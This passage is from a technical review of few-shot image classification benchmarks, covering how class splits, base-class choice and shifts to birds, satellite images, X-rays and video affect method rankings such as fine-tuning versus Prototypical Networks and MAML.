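The first term, summed over all classes, fits the two centres to the classes as a whole. In the second term, D measures how far apart the two distributions are, R is the researcher's target distance, and λ sets how strictly the method enforces that target. The 60% of classes that lean most towards the training centre become base classes, and the rest go alternately to testing and validation.

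They applied this to the 100 classes of miniImageNet and tested four methods: MAML, a version of MAML that adjusts only the last layer, Prototypical Networks, and an ordinary classifier's backbone with class averages on top. Accuracy was between 7 and 10 points lower on the hardest split (R = 0.96) than on a random one. Prototypical Networks, for example, fell from 69.7% to 60.4% in 5-shot tasks.

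The benchmark's standard split was easier than a random redivision of the same classes. All four methods scored about 5 points higher on it in 1-shot tasks, although the difference was 2 points or less in 5-shot tasks. A random division can be easier or harder by chance, so this doesn't show that anything is wrong with the standard one. But redividing the classes changed 1-shot scores by about 5 points, which is as much as many new methods gain.

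Arnold and Sha mainly wanted to know whether a system should adjust its backbone to each new task. On the hardest miniImageNet split, the ordinary classifier's backbone scored 61.9% in 5-shot tasks when left unchanged and 70.5% after five steps of fine-tuning on the support set. The same steps raised accuracy from 53.0% to 71.0% on CIFAR-100, but by only a point on a set of celebrity faces, where the result was still 2 points below Prototypical Networks.

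They conclude that adjusting the backbone matters most when the training classes are of little help. But they report the fine-tuned system only on the hardest splits, so the evidence that adjustment helps is stronger than the evidence that it matters most there. On CIFAR-100, MAML, which also adjusts its backbone, lost 11.5 points of accuracy per unit of distance, clearly less than the 14.9 lost by Prototypical Networks. On miniImageNet the losses were close, at 6.7 and 7.2, and the four methods ranked in the same 5-shot order on the hardest split as on the standard one.

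### Keeping the test and changing the training

The hard splits have the same weakness as the splits by category. They move the test classes further from the training classes, but they also make the test classes more alike, which makes the tasks themselves harder. Sbai, Couprie and Aubry (2020), in *Impact of base dataset design on few-shot image classification*, avoided this by keeping the same test tasks and replacing only the base classes used for training.

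They drew the replacements from a pool of 6,000 ImageNet classes, each with at least 900 pictures, that excludes the 1,000 classes miniImageNet comes from. First they picked 64 classes at random and took 600 pictures of each, the same numbers as in the standard training set. Their main method was a cosine classifier, which assigns a query picture to the class whose average features are closest in direction to the picture's own. On the standard miniImageNet test, its 5-shot accuracy was 78.95% after training on the standard base classes and 75.48% after training on the random ones.

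Training on the standard base classes therefore scores about 3.5 points higher than training on a random draw from ImageNet, with a margin of about 1.5 points on the random result. Sbai and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's base classes are related to its test classes. To check, they trained on the classes nearest to the test classes and on those farthest away. The nearest classes gave the best results and the farthest gave the worst, whether nearness was measured by image features or by WordNet.

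The gaps between the methods hardly changed. The cosine classifier led Prototypical Networks by 5.3 points with the standard base classes and by 5.2 with the random ones, and its lead over Matching Networks went from 9.8 to 10.0 points. The overlap in miniImageNet therefore doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know which of these three methods is best on everyday photographs.

The result for birds was very different. CUB contains photographs of 200 bird species, and its standard split uses 100 for training and 50 others for testing. Sbai and colleagues compared training on those 100 species with training on their ImageNet pool, after removing the 296 ImageNet classes that contained the closest matches to the test birds. The table shows 5-way 5-shot accuracy on the test birds, in per cent.

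| Method | 100 other bird species (5,885 pictures) | 64 random classes (38,400 pictures) | 5,704 classes (6.8 million pictures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine classifier | 90.3 | 58.0 | 90.9 |
| Prototypical Networks | 87.8 | 52.5 | 68.6 |
| Matching Networks | 85.1 | 46.3 | 59.9 |

The cosine classifier lost 32 points when it was trained on more than six times as many pictures, but of the wrong things. It needed 6.8 million pictures to do as well as it had with fewer than 6,000 pictures of other birds. The order of the methods stayed the same in all three columns, but the cosine classifier's lead over Prototypical Networks grew from 2.5 points to 5.5 and then to 22. On the standard bird benchmark alone, the two methods would have looked nearly equal.

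Besides similarity, the number of base classes and the number of pictures in each also matter. With the total fixed at 38,400 pictures, 384 classes of 100 pictures each gave about 5 points more on miniImageNet than 64 classes of 600. Prototypical Networks and Matching Networks did best with as few as 30 pictures per class. Sbai and colleagues point out that the standard 64-by-600 format may therefore favour some methods over others, and they consider the standard benchmarks to cover "only a very specific scenario".

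*Learning to Select Base Classes for Few-shot Classification* (2020) describes the similarity ratio, which earlier researchers proposed as a measure of how good a set of base classes is. The ratio divides a novel class's average similarity to its K most similar base classes by its average similarity to all base classes. It is high when a few base classes closely resemble the novel class and the training set is otherwise varied, and few-shot accuracy tends to rise with it.

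### Training on a different kind of image

All of these studies changed which photographs a system trains on. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues also replaced the photographs with other kinds of image. They used eight datasets:

- miniImageNet and CIFAR-FS, which consist of photographs;
- Omniglot and two further sets of handwritten characters, one Greek and one from historical East Asian documents;
- Egyptian hieroglyphs;
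- handwritten music notation;
- medical images of organs.

They tested Matching Networks, Prototypical Networks and Relation Networks on each dataset under three conditions. Same-domain training used other classes from the same dataset, as in the standard benchmarks. Other-domain training used one of the other datasets, and they averaged the results over all possible source datasets. With no prior training, the network learned only from each task's support set. The tasks had 5 or 20 classes and 1, 5 or 10 examples per class, and each experiment covered 4,000 test tasks.

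They define the gain from training on a source m, when the test tasks come from dataset t, as

Δ(m, t) = Acc(m, t) − Acc(∅, t)

where Acc is accuracy and ∅ stands for no prior training. The optimistic bias of the standard benchmarks is the extra gain from same-domain training:

B(t) = Δ(same, t) − Δ(other, t)

The accuracy without prior training appears in both gains and cancels out, so the bias is the accuracy after same-domain training minus the average accuracy after other-domain training. The table gives the results in percentage points, before any adjustment to the new task.

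| Test dataset | Gain, same domain | Gain, other domain | Optimistic bias | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | 9.97 | 7.95 | 2.02 | 20% |
| CIFAR-FS | 13.43 | 10.45 | 2.98 | 22% |
| Average of all eight | 33.41 | 23.75 | 9.66 | 29% |

On average, training on the right kind of image added nearly 10 points of accuracy, even though no test class appeared in training. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues conclude that results from class-disjoint splits overestimate how well a system will do when labelled images of that kind are scarce.

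On miniImageNet, however, the bias was only 2 points. If all eight datasets count equally, the bias averaged about 12 points on the six that don't consist of everyday photographs, which cover handwriting, hieroglyphs, music and organs. Those six account for most of the overall figure of 9.66, so that figure is weak evidence of bias on miniImageNet.

The bias on miniImageNet was small partly because same-domain training added only 10 points there, compared with 37 to 46 on the characters, hieroglyphs and music symbols. The loss on miniImageNet was 20% of the gain, not so far below the average of 29%.

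The networks may also have been too weak to benefit much from the right photographs. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues rescaled all pictures to 40 by 40 pixels so that they could use one network for every dataset. This left miniImageNet pictures with less than a quarter of their usual pixels. They trained on 4,000 practice tasks, while Chen and colleagues used 60,000 for the 1-shot case. Their same-domain accuracy on Omniglot's 5-way 1-shot tasks was 62.3%, but Wertheimer and Hariharan (2019) note in *Few-Shot Learning with Localization in Realistic Settings* that published results on Omniglot regularly exceed 98%. All three methods also date from 2016 or 2017.

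Devos and Grossglauser (2019) used a stronger network and found a much larger drop in accuracy on miniImageNet. In *Regression Networks for Meta-Learning Few-Shot Classification*, they trained four methods on the CUB bird dataset and tested them on miniImageNet, using a ten-layer network and 224 by 224 pixel images. In 5-shot tasks, Prototypical Networks scored 53.6%, compared with 73.8% when trained on miniImageNet's own base classes. The other three methods lost between 17 and 25 points.

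The bird collection is also smaller and far less varied than miniImageNet's training set, so some of that loss is unrelated to the kind of image. Still, bird photographs are much closer to miniImageNet than music notation is. The bias is probably more than 2 points for the networks people use.

### Some sources are much better than others

Results also vary widely depending on which other domain is used for training. In Omniglot's 20-way 5-shot tasks, Galan-Cuenca and colleagues measured 61.7% after same-domain training and an average of 53.8% after other-domain training. The other-domain results ranged from 45.5% to 72.6%, so training on the best source gave a result about 11 points higher than training on Omniglot's own classes. This may be because Omniglot has only 20 drawings of each character, while the Greek and East Asian sets average hundreds or more.

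Prior training on a poorly chosen source can lower accuracy. In 20-way tasks on the two photograph collections, the systems were less accurate on average after training on other domains than with no prior training.

Across all the datasets, training on the best source gave results 11.2 points higher on average than training on the worst, even after the systems had adjusted to each new task. This gap is larger than the average bias. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues therefore looked for ways to choose a source before training on it. Choosing a source of the same broad type, such as photographs for a photograph task, came within 2.4 points of the best choice in the median case. Using a score that combined many measures of similarity came within 1.4 points. They selected that score by comparing it with measured gains, so it may do worse on a new dataset.

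The source data doesn't need labels either. One version treated every unlabelled picture as its own class and made that class's examples by cropping, rotating and recolouring the picture. After adjustment to the new task, the average gain was 27.71 points, compared to 27.97 with real labels.

### How much the support set can make up for

The systems in the table above finished training before each test task. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues also tried training them further on practice tasks made only from the labelled support pictures. This added 7.69 points on average after other-domain training but only 1.37 after same-domain training. The difference between these gains would reduce the bias from 9.66 points to about 3.3.

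A system can therefore learn much of what gives same-domain training its advantage from the test task itself, if it has enough examples. After other-domain training, the adjustment added 3.8 points with one example per class and 10.2 with ten. With only one, the practice query has to be the same picture as the practice example, so the system has little to learn from it. After same-domain training, adjusting to one example per class lowered accuracy slightly.

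This agrees with what Arnold and Sha found when they fine-tuned on hard splits. It also means that same-domain benchmarks understate the value of methods that adjust to each task, because there is almost nothing left for the adjustment to improve.

### When related pictures are available

Defenders of the standard split can argue that it matches a real situation. Many organisations have plenty of labelled pictures of some classes and need to add a few more classes of the same kind. A bird-watching app, for example, may have thousands of pictures of robins and four of a rare warbler. Training it on handwriting instead of birds, just to make the test fair, would make little sense.

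Wertheimer and Hariharan give evidence that such collections are common. They list five well-known image datasets, covering everyday objects, scenes, clothing and materials, in which the most common classes have at least ten times as many pictures as the least common. Two of these datasets were still heavily imbalanced after their makers had tried to even out the numbers. Anyone who collects pictures without balancing the classes will usually have a few big classes and many small ones, and the big ones can serve as base classes.

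Same-domain training is fair for these users, who will actually get the 9.66-point benefit. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues object that when pictures of the target classes are scarce, labelled pictures of related classes usually are too. That is plausible for a hospital with a new type of scan but not for the bird app. Neither side has counted how often each situation occurs.

Even for the bird app, the standard split doesn't fully match the real task. It chooses the novel classes at random, but in practice they are the rare ones, which may differ from the common ones in where and how people photograph them. The possible answers in a benchmark task also include only novel classes, while the app has to tell the rare warbler from the common warblers it trained on.

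Users who have no related pictures may be able to collect and label a few thousand pictures of common relatives, even where the target classes themselves are too rare to photograph. In the bird experiment of Sbai and colleagues, the best method did as well with 100 related species, at about 59 pictures each, as with millions of unrelated photographs.

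## Do the methods that win on miniImageNet also win on other kinds of image?

People who have no pictures related to their target classes usually start from a network trained on everyday photographs. Published miniImageNet scores are the obvious guide for choosing a few-shot method to use with it. Two experiments from 2019 tested whether the leading methods stay ahead on other kinds of picture. The results were mixed, although later researchers often cite both experiments as evidence that the ranking reverses.

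### From everyday objects to birds

Chen and colleagues argued that a practical test should train on general classes and test on fine-grained ones, because pictures of general classes are fairly easy to collect and those of fine-grained classes are harder. They trained six methods on miniImageNet and tested them on CUB, the bird collection. Two of the methods, plain fine-tuning (which uses a linear classifier) and Baseline++, keep the backbone frozen during fine-tuning. The other four were Matching Networks, Prototypical Networks, Relation Networks and MAML.

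All six methods used the same 18-layer backbone, ResNet-18, and the same random crops, flips and colour changes to vary the training pictures. Each of the 600 test tasks used five species from a set of 50 bird species, with five labelled pictures and 16 pictures to classify per species. The table compares the accuracies, in per cent, with two ordinary benchmark results from the same study, where the training and test classes came from one collection.

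| Method | Trained and tested on miniImageNet | Trained on miniImageNet, tested on birds | Trained and tested on birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline++ | 75.68 | 62.04 | 83.58 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 74.27 | 65.57 | 82.85 |
| Prototypical Networks | 73.68 | 62.02 | 86.64 |
| Relation Networks | 69.83 | 57.71 | 84.05 |
| Matching Networks | 68.88 | 53.07 | 84.45 |
| MAML | 65.72 | 51.34 | 83.47 |

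The six methods trained on miniImageNet ranked almost the same on the birds as on miniImageNet itself. Only one of the 15 pairs changed order, the two forms of fine-tuning, which swapped places at the top. Plain fine-tuning came first on the birds, 3.6 points ahead of Prototypical Networks and 14 ahead of MAML. Chen and colleagues concluded that the few-shot algorithms of the time failed to deal with domain shift, but plain fine-tuning had already beaten all four meta-learning methods on miniImageNet.

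Plain fine-tuning's lead over Prototypical Networks grew from 0.6 points on miniImageNet to 3.6 on the other kinds of image, and its lead over Matching Networks grew from 5.4 to 12.5. The methods ranked in nearly the same order, but the miniImageNet results understated how much the choice between them mattered.

The methods' ranking on bird pictures depended heavily on the pictures used for training. When the methods trained on other bird species, Prototypical Networks came first and plain fine-tuning last, and nine of the 15 pairs of methods reversed order. For someone with no bird pictures to train on, the miniImageNet ranking would therefore have been a better guide than the ranking on the standard bird benchmark.

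The result looked like an upset because fine-tuning had been far behind in the miniImageNet scores published before this study. With five examples per class, it scored 51.0%, against 68.2% for Prototypical Networks. Those figures came from small four-layer networks, and earlier researchers had trained the fine-tuning baseline without data augmentation (varying the training pictures). When Chen and colleagues reran it on a four-layer network, augmentation raised its accuracy from 54.5% to 62.5%, but it was still last of the six methods, level with MAML. With ResNet-18, it came second. Changing the backbone on miniImageNet reversed the order of six of the 15 pairs of methods, while changing the test pictures to birds reversed only one.

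So a reader who trusted the published scores would have chosen a poor method, mostly because those scores came from a weak backbone and a poorly trained baseline. A careful comparison on miniImageNet would have given nearly the right answer.

Devos and Grossglauser ran a similar test with a ten-layer backbone, ResNet-10, and four methods that all classify by comparing features. One was their own, Regression Networks. It takes the features of a class's support pictures, finds the weighted sum of them that comes closest to the query's features, and uses the remaining distance to decide how well the class fits:

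d(e, S) = minₐ ‖e − Sa‖

Here e is the query's feature list, the columns of S are the features of one class's support pictures, and a holds the weights. After training on miniImageNet, the four methods ranked in the same order on the birds as on miniImageNet, with Regression Networks first and Prototypical Networks second. The lead of Regression Networks grew from a negligible 0.3 points on miniImageNet to a useful 3.5 on the birds.

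When the methods were trained on bird images instead, Matching Networks overtook Relation Networks for third place on both the bird tasks and the miniImageNet tasks. The ranking depended on the training images rather than the test images, though only the bottom two methods switched places.

Fine-tuning gave the opposite result on handwriting. Chen and colleagues trained the six methods on Omniglot without its Latin characters, then tested them on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits and English letters. With one example per class, plain fine-tuning scored 63.9% and Baseline++ 64.7%, while the meta-learning methods scored between 70.4% and 75.6%. Both forms of fine-tuning also scored lowest on Omniglot's own tasks. With five examples per class, all six methods scored within three points of each other.

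Chen and colleagues think fine-tuning fit the base classes too closely because they left out crops and flips for handwriting, which made the training images less varied. Whatever the reason, switching to a different kind of image doesn't always favour fine-tuning.

### From photographs to satellite images and X-rays

Bird pictures are still colour photographs of familiar things. Guo, Codella and colleagues (2019), in *A Broader Study of Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning*, wanted a test that went further, and assembled four collections that differ from everyday photographs to increasing degrees:

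- CropDiseases has photographs of diseased plants, which are natural images of a specialised subject.
- EuroSAT has satellite images, which are in colour and show natural scenes but lack perspective.
- ISIC has close-up images of skin lesions, which lack perspective and don't show a natural scene.
- ChestX has chest X-rays, which lack perspective, natural scenes and colour.

Every method was trained on the base classes of miniImageNet with a ResNet-10 backbone. The test tasks were 5-way, with 15 query images and 5, 20 or 50 labelled images per class, so none were 1-shot. The four image collections and three numbers of labelled images made twelve settings, and in each one every method was tested on the same 600 tasks.

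The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four collections. "Frozen backbone" is the plain fine-tuning used in the bird experiment, and "whole network" also adjusts every layer of the backbone. The untrained network has a backbone with random weights, and only its classifier learns from the support set.

| Method | 5 examples | 20 examples | 50 examples | All twelve settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
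| Fine-tuning, whole network | 60.6 | 68.4 | 72.6 | 67.2 |
| Fine-tuning, frozen backbone | 58.0 | 65.5 | 69.2 | 64.2 |
| Prototypical Networks | 54.2 | 62.0 | 63.2 | 59.8 |
| MetaOptNet | 47.9 | 59.3 | 64.9 | 57.4 |
| Relation Networks | 48.2 | 55.8 | 59.4 | 54.5 |
| Untrained network | 46.8 | 56.3 | 58.8 | 54.0 |
| Matching Networks | 47.5 | 55.7 | 47.4 | 50.2 |
| MAML | 53.3 | 62.9 | not run | see below |

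Fine-tuning won at every number of examples. Guo and colleagues write in their abstract that all meta-learning methods fall short of simple fine-tuning "by 12.8% average accuracy", but the gap in percentage points is smaller. Prototypical Networks, the best meta-learning method, averaged 59.78%, about 7.5 points below the 67.23% for fine-tuning the whole network. The 12.8% is probably a relative difference, because fine-tuning only the last layer of the backbone averaged 67.41%, which is 12.8% more than 59.78%.

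About 4.5 of the 7.5 points remain when the backbone stays frozen. Adjusting the backbone to each task accounts for the other three.

### MAML's missing results

MAML's published average of 38.75% counts four missing results as zero. MAML ran out of memory with 50 examples per class, so it has results in only eight of the twelve settings, but the average divides their sum by twelve. Taken at face value, the average would make MAML by far the worst method and much worse than an untrained network.

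When its total is divided by the eight settings it was run in, MAML averages 58.12%, almost the same as Prototypical Networks' 58.10% in those settings. Fine-tuning the whole network averages 64.5%, more than six points above both. Guo and colleagues left MAML out of their summary chart because of the missing runs, but they print the 38.75% in the text, where readers can easily mistake it for a real score.

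The correction affects the ranking. On miniImageNet, with the same type of backbone and five examples, Chen and colleagues found that MAML came last with 66.6%, six points behind Prototypical Networks. On the four new collections, MAML matched Prototypical Networks and beat Relation Networks and Matching Networks in all eight settings. The other three meta-learning methods that both studies tested at 5 shots kept their order, and fine-tuning stayed ahead of them all. The two groups trained their networks differently, which may explain part of MAML's rise.

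### Rankings that depend on the number of examples

MetaOptNet was among the strongest methods on miniImageNet at the time. For each task, it fits a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, to the features of the support pictures, and it trains the backbone to produce features that suit this classifier. In *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation*, Setlur, Li and Smith (2021) found it 1.5 points ahead of Prototypical Networks on 5-shot miniImageNet tasks.

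With five examples per class, MetaOptNet trailed Prototypical Networks on all four new collections, by 6.2 points on average. This is a true reversal, because MetaOptNet is the newer method and had earlier overtaken Prototypical Networks. Guo and colleagues drew attention to the reversal, and MetaOptNet is also behind on their average over twelve settings.

Despite its lower overall average, MetaOptNet was the better choice for someone with 50 labelled images per class. Its deficit shrank to 2.8 points with 20 examples, and with 50 it led on all four collections, by 1.7 points on average. The lead was about three points on satellite and skin images but a negligible 0.03 points on chest X-rays.

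The best classifier for fine-tuning also depends on the number of examples per class. A cosine classifier was 0.8 points better than a linear one with five examples and 2.8 points worse with 50. Guo and colleagues suggest that one typical direction per class poorly describes a large and varied set of examples. MiniImageNet results normally cover only one and five examples per class, so they can't show whether the ranking changes at 20 or 50.

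### The untrained network that beat Matching Networks

The most quoted finding from this benchmark is that an untrained network beat Matching Networks, averaging 53.99% to 50.21%. This suggests that meta-learning on photographs did harm. However, the whole difference comes from the tasks with 50 examples, where Matching Networks scored 47.4% and the untrained network 58.8%. With 5 or 20 examples, the two scored within a point of each other.

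Matching Networks became less accurate when given more examples. On satellite images, accuracy fell from 77.1% with 20 examples to 54.4% with 50, and on crop diseases it fell from 76.4% to 58.5%. The kind of image can't explain these drops, since the images were the same in both cases. A more likely cause is how the method, or this implementation of it, handles large support sets.

Matching Networks still did poorly, only tying with the random features of an untrained network at 5 and 20 examples. Relation Networks did little better, beating the untrained network by half a point overall. The comparison is somewhat uneven, though, because the untrained network had a classifier that trained on up to 250 labelled images in each task, while Matching Networks learn nothing new at that stage.

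### An improvement that turned into a loss

Guo and colleagues also tested feature-wise transformation, a technique designed for test images that differ in kind from the training images. It adds layers that rescale and shift the network's features. In earlier experiments, it had raised accuracy when networks were trained on one collection of natural photographs and tested on another.

On the four new collections, it lowered the average accuracy of all three methods that used it. Matching Networks lost 3.7 points, Prototypical Networks 3.1 and Relation Networks 1.9. Accuracy fell in 30 of the 36 individual comparisons. Three of the six exceptions were Matching Networks with 50 examples, which already had unusually low accuracy without it. A gain between two kinds of photograph therefore did not predict a gain on satellite images or skin lesions.

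Fine-tuning can also make a method less accurate. *Free Lunch to Meet the Gap* (2025) reports this for the method that rebuilds a query's features from the support images, especially on collections very different from the training photographs. The paper suggests that the method's features overfit easily when there are only a few examples. The 2026 experiments of Galan-Cuenca and colleagues don't show which of the three methods wins, because their main averages combine all three.

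### Chest X-rays are hard in themselves

Every method in the 2019 benchmark did best on crop diseases, then on satellite images, skin lesions and chest X-rays, in that order. Guo and colleagues took this as a sign that accuracy falls as images become less like everyday photographs. But the collections also differ in how hard their classes are to tell apart. An untrained person can distinguish two leaf diseases more easily than two lung conditions on an X-ray, and the same may be true of a network.

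*Understanding Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning Based on Domain Similarity and Few-Shot Difficulty* (Oh et al., 2022) separated the two explanations. It measured difficulty by training a network on a labelled fifth of each collection's images and running few-shot tasks on the rest. The kind of image doesn't change in this test, so low accuracy means that the classes are hard to distinguish.

The table compares their results with those of Guo and colleagues for a frozen backbone trained on miniImageNet. Both used ResNet-10 and 5-way 5-shot tasks. Random guessing gives 20% accuracy, so the last column shows how much of the accuracy above 20% remains when the training images are everyday photographs.

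| Test images | Trained on photographs | Trained on the same kind of image | Share of above-chance accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop diseases | 87.5% | 99.0% | 85% |
| Satellite images | 75.7% | 95.4% | 74% |
| Skin lesions | 43.6% | 56.9% | 64% |
| Chest X-rays | 25.4% | 36.6% | 32% |

Even a network trained on labelled chest X-rays reached only 36.6%, so most of the 62-point difference between crop diseases and X-rays exists even when the kind of image stays the same. Distance from photographs seems to matter too, because the share of accuracy that survives a change in the kind of image falls in the order that Guo and colleagues proposed. For X-rays, that share is rough because it is based on a margin of five points above guessing.

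Oh and colleagues also measured the distance between collections. They averaged the features of each class and calculated how far they would have to move the class averages of one collection to turn them into those of the other (the earth mover's distance). The four collections were almost equally far from miniImageNet, at 21.1 for satellite images, 21.7 for crop diseases, 22.2 for skin lesions and 22.3 for chest X-rays. The birds were slightly closer, at 19.4. Such small differences can hardly explain why accuracy ranges from 25% to 87%.

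In another experiment, they trained networks without labels on a fifth of the target images, using SimCLR, which teaches a network to recognise two altered copies of a picture as the same picture. Compared with ordinary training on the full ImageNet, this raised 5-shot accuracy from 92.8% to 97.4% on crop diseases and from 84.7% to 87.8% on satellite images, but it made no real difference on chest X-rays (25.1% against 25.5%). This also suggests that distance is not the main problem, since training on the target images should otherwise have helped everywhere.

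Results are similar with more recent methods and backbones. *Reviving In-domain Fine-tuning Methods for Source-Free Cross-domain Few-shot Learning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists 1-shot results for eight methods built on a pretrained vision transformer. All eight score between 81% and 85% on crop diseases, but between 21.7% and 23.4% on chest X-rays.

Chest X-rays are therefore a poor test of which method is better. With five examples per class, the meta-learning methods in the 2019 benchmark all scored between 22.4% and 24.1%, with margins of error of up to one point. Including the X-rays in an average makes the methods look more alike than they are on usable tasks. Whole-network fine-tuning leads Prototypical Networks by 7.5 points across all four collections, but by 8.7 points when the X-rays are left out.

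### The same pattern in video

Recognising actions in short videos is a separate few-shot problem with its own benchmarks. Markham, Balamurali and Hill (2024), in *Understanding the Cross-Domain Capabilities of Video-Based Few-Shot Action Recognition Models*, asked whether rankings there hold up any better. They tested five methods:

- Prototypical Networks, applied to the average features of a video's frames;
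- STRM and MoLo, two newer methods that also model how the frames follow one another;
- simple transfer, the video version of plain fine-tuning;
- CDFSL-V, a method designed for changes in the kind of video, which also trains on unlabelled target videos.

The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, over 10,000 tasks in the 5-way 5-shot setting. Every method except CDFSL-V used a ResNet-34 backbone pretrained on ImageNet. "Everyday actions" refers to HMDB51, a collection of film and internet clips of people jumping, kissing, turning cartwheels and so on. "YouTube actions" refers to UCF101, a similar collection.

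| Method | Dives, trained on other dives | Dives, trained on everyday actions | YouTube actions, trained on everyday actions | Drone gestures, trained on everyday actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical Networks | 64.7 | 34.7 | 90.9 | 23.8 |
| STRM | 79.5 | 37.5 | 91.2 | 30.9 |
| MoLo | 83.7 | 36.7 | 89.6 | 24.6 |
| Simple transfer | 61.5 | 36.2 | 82.2 | 48.1 |
| CDFSL-V | 22.9 | 26.2 | 46.3 | 23.9 |

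Simple transfer trailed the three methods above it in the table by 7 to 9 points on the YouTube clips, which are similar to the training videos. But it beat the best of the three by 17 points on gestures for steering a drone, which were filmed from the air against plain grass. Markham and colleagues report a lead of over 12 points, comparing each method's best result across five choices of training data.

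In the diving results, MoLo's extra modelling of motion helped a great deal, but only when the system had trained on the same kind of motion. MoLo led Prototypical Networks by 19 points after training on other dives and by 2 points after training on everyday actions, and was slightly behind after training on UCF101.

The evidence for simple transfer is weaker than the evidence that MoLo lost its lead. It comes from one distant collection of only 178 videos of seven gestures, and the advantage disappeared with one example per class because every method did badly. CDFSL-V's poor results may also be partly due to its training sets, which were less than a quarter the size of the one its designers used.

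### When the test tasks resemble the training tasks

Setlur and colleagues argue that miniImageNet already tests methods on a different distribution of tasks from the one they were trained on, because it keeps the base and novel classes apart. All these comparisons instead assume that the shift begins with the other kinds of image.

MiniImageNet's test tasks can't be a fresh sample from the same pool of classes as its training tasks, even though the pictures are of the same kind. Meta-learning uses thousands of training tasks with five classes each. If the training and test tasks were drawn at random from one small pool, both would cover most of it and share many classes. If the pool were huge, the training tasks would include thousands of different classes. MiniImageNet has only 64 training classes, and its test tasks use none of them.

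This matters because some applications produce fresh samples of the same tasks. Setlur and colleagues built two such tests. In one, each task is to read one person's handwriting from a single example of each character. They divided about 3,500 writers at random, so the new writers wrote the same characters as the training writers. In the other, each task imitates a shopper who wants shoes with two particular attributes, and the system has to pick out the shoes that have both. The attribute pairs for training and testing came from the same 36 attributes.

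The comparison covered Prototypical Networks, two versions of MetaOptNet (one with a support vector machine and one with ridge regression, another linear classifier) and a simplified MAML. The table gives accuracy in per cent. In the new-attributes column, the test shoppers care about attributes that never occurred in training. The shoe tasks have two classes and the miniImageNet tasks have five, and all three of those columns use five examples per class.

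| Method | Handwriting, new writers | Shoes, same attributes | Shoes, new attributes | miniImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical Networks | 94.7 | 86.6 | 74.7 | 76.2 |
| MetaOptNet, ridge regression | 94.7 | 85.6 | 73.5 | 77.2 |
| MetaOptNet, support vector machine | 94.2 | 85.1 | 72.8 | 77.7 |
| Simplified MAML | not run | 80.1 | 68.1 | 76.0 |

The first three methods rank in opposite orders on the shoes and on miniImageNet. The differences in the table are small, but with only 50 training tasks for the shoes, Prototypical Networks led the support vector machine version by 3.6 points.

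This alone doesn't show that the match between training and test tasks causes the reversal. Prototypical Networks also came first on shoes with new attributes, where the tasks no longer match, so something else about shoes, or about two-class tasks, may favour them.

In a better-controlled experiment, Setlur and colleagues built new tasks from about 700 unused ImageNet photographs of each miniImageNet training class. On these tasks the four methods ranked as they had on handwriting and shoes, with Prototypical Networks first. Two methods based on ordinary pretraining, including the fine-tuning baseline of Chen and colleagues, had beaten all the meta-learning methods on novel classes, but they did not beat the best meta-learning method on the training classes. The photographs came from the same source in both comparisons, so switching from novel to training classes was enough to change the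 ranking.

The same happened with training choices. Prototypical Networks took an early lead on miniImageNet partly by training on practice tasks with more classes than the test tasks. Setlur and colleagues found that this raised accuracy on novel classes but lowered it on new tasks from the base classes. A developer whose users keep bringing the same classes would do better without the extra classes in each practice task.

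Some reversals may also arise by chance from which test classes a benchmark includes. Setlur and colleagues took two trained systems whose accuracy differed by 0.5 points over 120 ImageNet classes and compared them on random sets of 20 of those classes, the number in miniImageNet's test set. The system with lower overall accuracy scored higher in 15% of the sets, even though the kind of image had not changed.

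## Why do methods lose their lead when the kind of image changes?

On miniImageNet, plain fine-tuning was about level with Prototypical Networks, the best of the older meta-learning methods, but it was clearly ahead on birds, crop diseases and satellite images. Researchers have proposed four main explanations for such changes in ranking. Meta-learning may fit a system too closely to the kind of task it was trained on. High scores on miniImageNet may mostly reflect good features learned beforehand, which makes them weak evidence that a method can learn anything new. Some methods may learn too little from the support set when a task is unfamiliar. Finally, networks may rely on backgrounds, which change along with the classes.

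The experiments behind these explanations can show that a mechanism exists, but most used only miniImageNet, and only a few also changed the kind of image.

### Practising on the wrong tasks

Meta-learning assumes that practice tasks match test tasks, but on miniImageNet the match is only rough because the two have different classes. In *Meta-Baseline*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), a different group from the one that ran the bird experiment, measured what happens as practice continues.

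Meta-Baseline first trains a ResNet-12 as an ordinary classifier on all the base classes. It then removes the network's last layer and assigns each query to the class whose average features point in most nearly the same direction as the query's. In a second stage, it trains the same network further on few-shot practice tasks, using the same rule.

During the second stage they tracked accuracy on two sets of tasks, one with new pictures of the base classes and one with novel classes. Accuracy on the base classes kept rising, while accuracy on the novel classes could fall. This also happened with 800 base classes from ImageNet, so more training data did not prevent it.

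They also skipped the first stage and trained on practice tasks from the start. The table gives the 5-way accuracies on miniImageNet, in per cent.

| Training | Base classes, 1-shot | Novel classes, 1-shot | Base classes, 5-shot | Novel classes, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, then practice tasks | 86.42 | 63.33 | 93.54 | 80.02 |
| Practice tasks only | 86.74 | 58.54 | 94.47 | 74.95 |

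Training only on practice tasks was slightly better for the base classes but about 5 points worse for the novel ones. This fits Setlur and colleagues' finding that meta-learning methods rank higher on tasks from the training classes.

Practice still helped on balance, raising 1-shot accuracy on miniImageNet's novel classes from 58.9% to 63.2% when Chen, Liu and colleagues chose the stopping point with validation tasks. The gain depended on how closely the novel classes resembled the base classes. With 64 base classes from tieredImageNet, practice added 1.5 points when the base and novel classes came from separate categories, and 4.2 points when the classes were split at random. The random split also changed the test tasks, which may account for some of the difference.

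In one experiment that went beyond ImageNet, they trained on eight of the ten image collections in Meta-Dataset and tested on all ten. The second stage lowered accuracy by about 10 points on the two collections left out of training, from 69.3% to 59.5% on traffic signs and from 53.1% to 43.6% on MSCOCO, which shows everyday objects. It raised accuracy by about 12 points on handwriting, aircraft and sketches, which were all in the training data.

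This is weaker support for the first explanation than it looks, because accuracy also fell by 7 points on ImageNet and on flowers, which were both in the training data. When the model was trained on ImageNet alone, the second stage made no significant difference on any collection. Practice can therefore reduce accuracy on unfamiliar images, but it doesn't always.

### Features that need no changing

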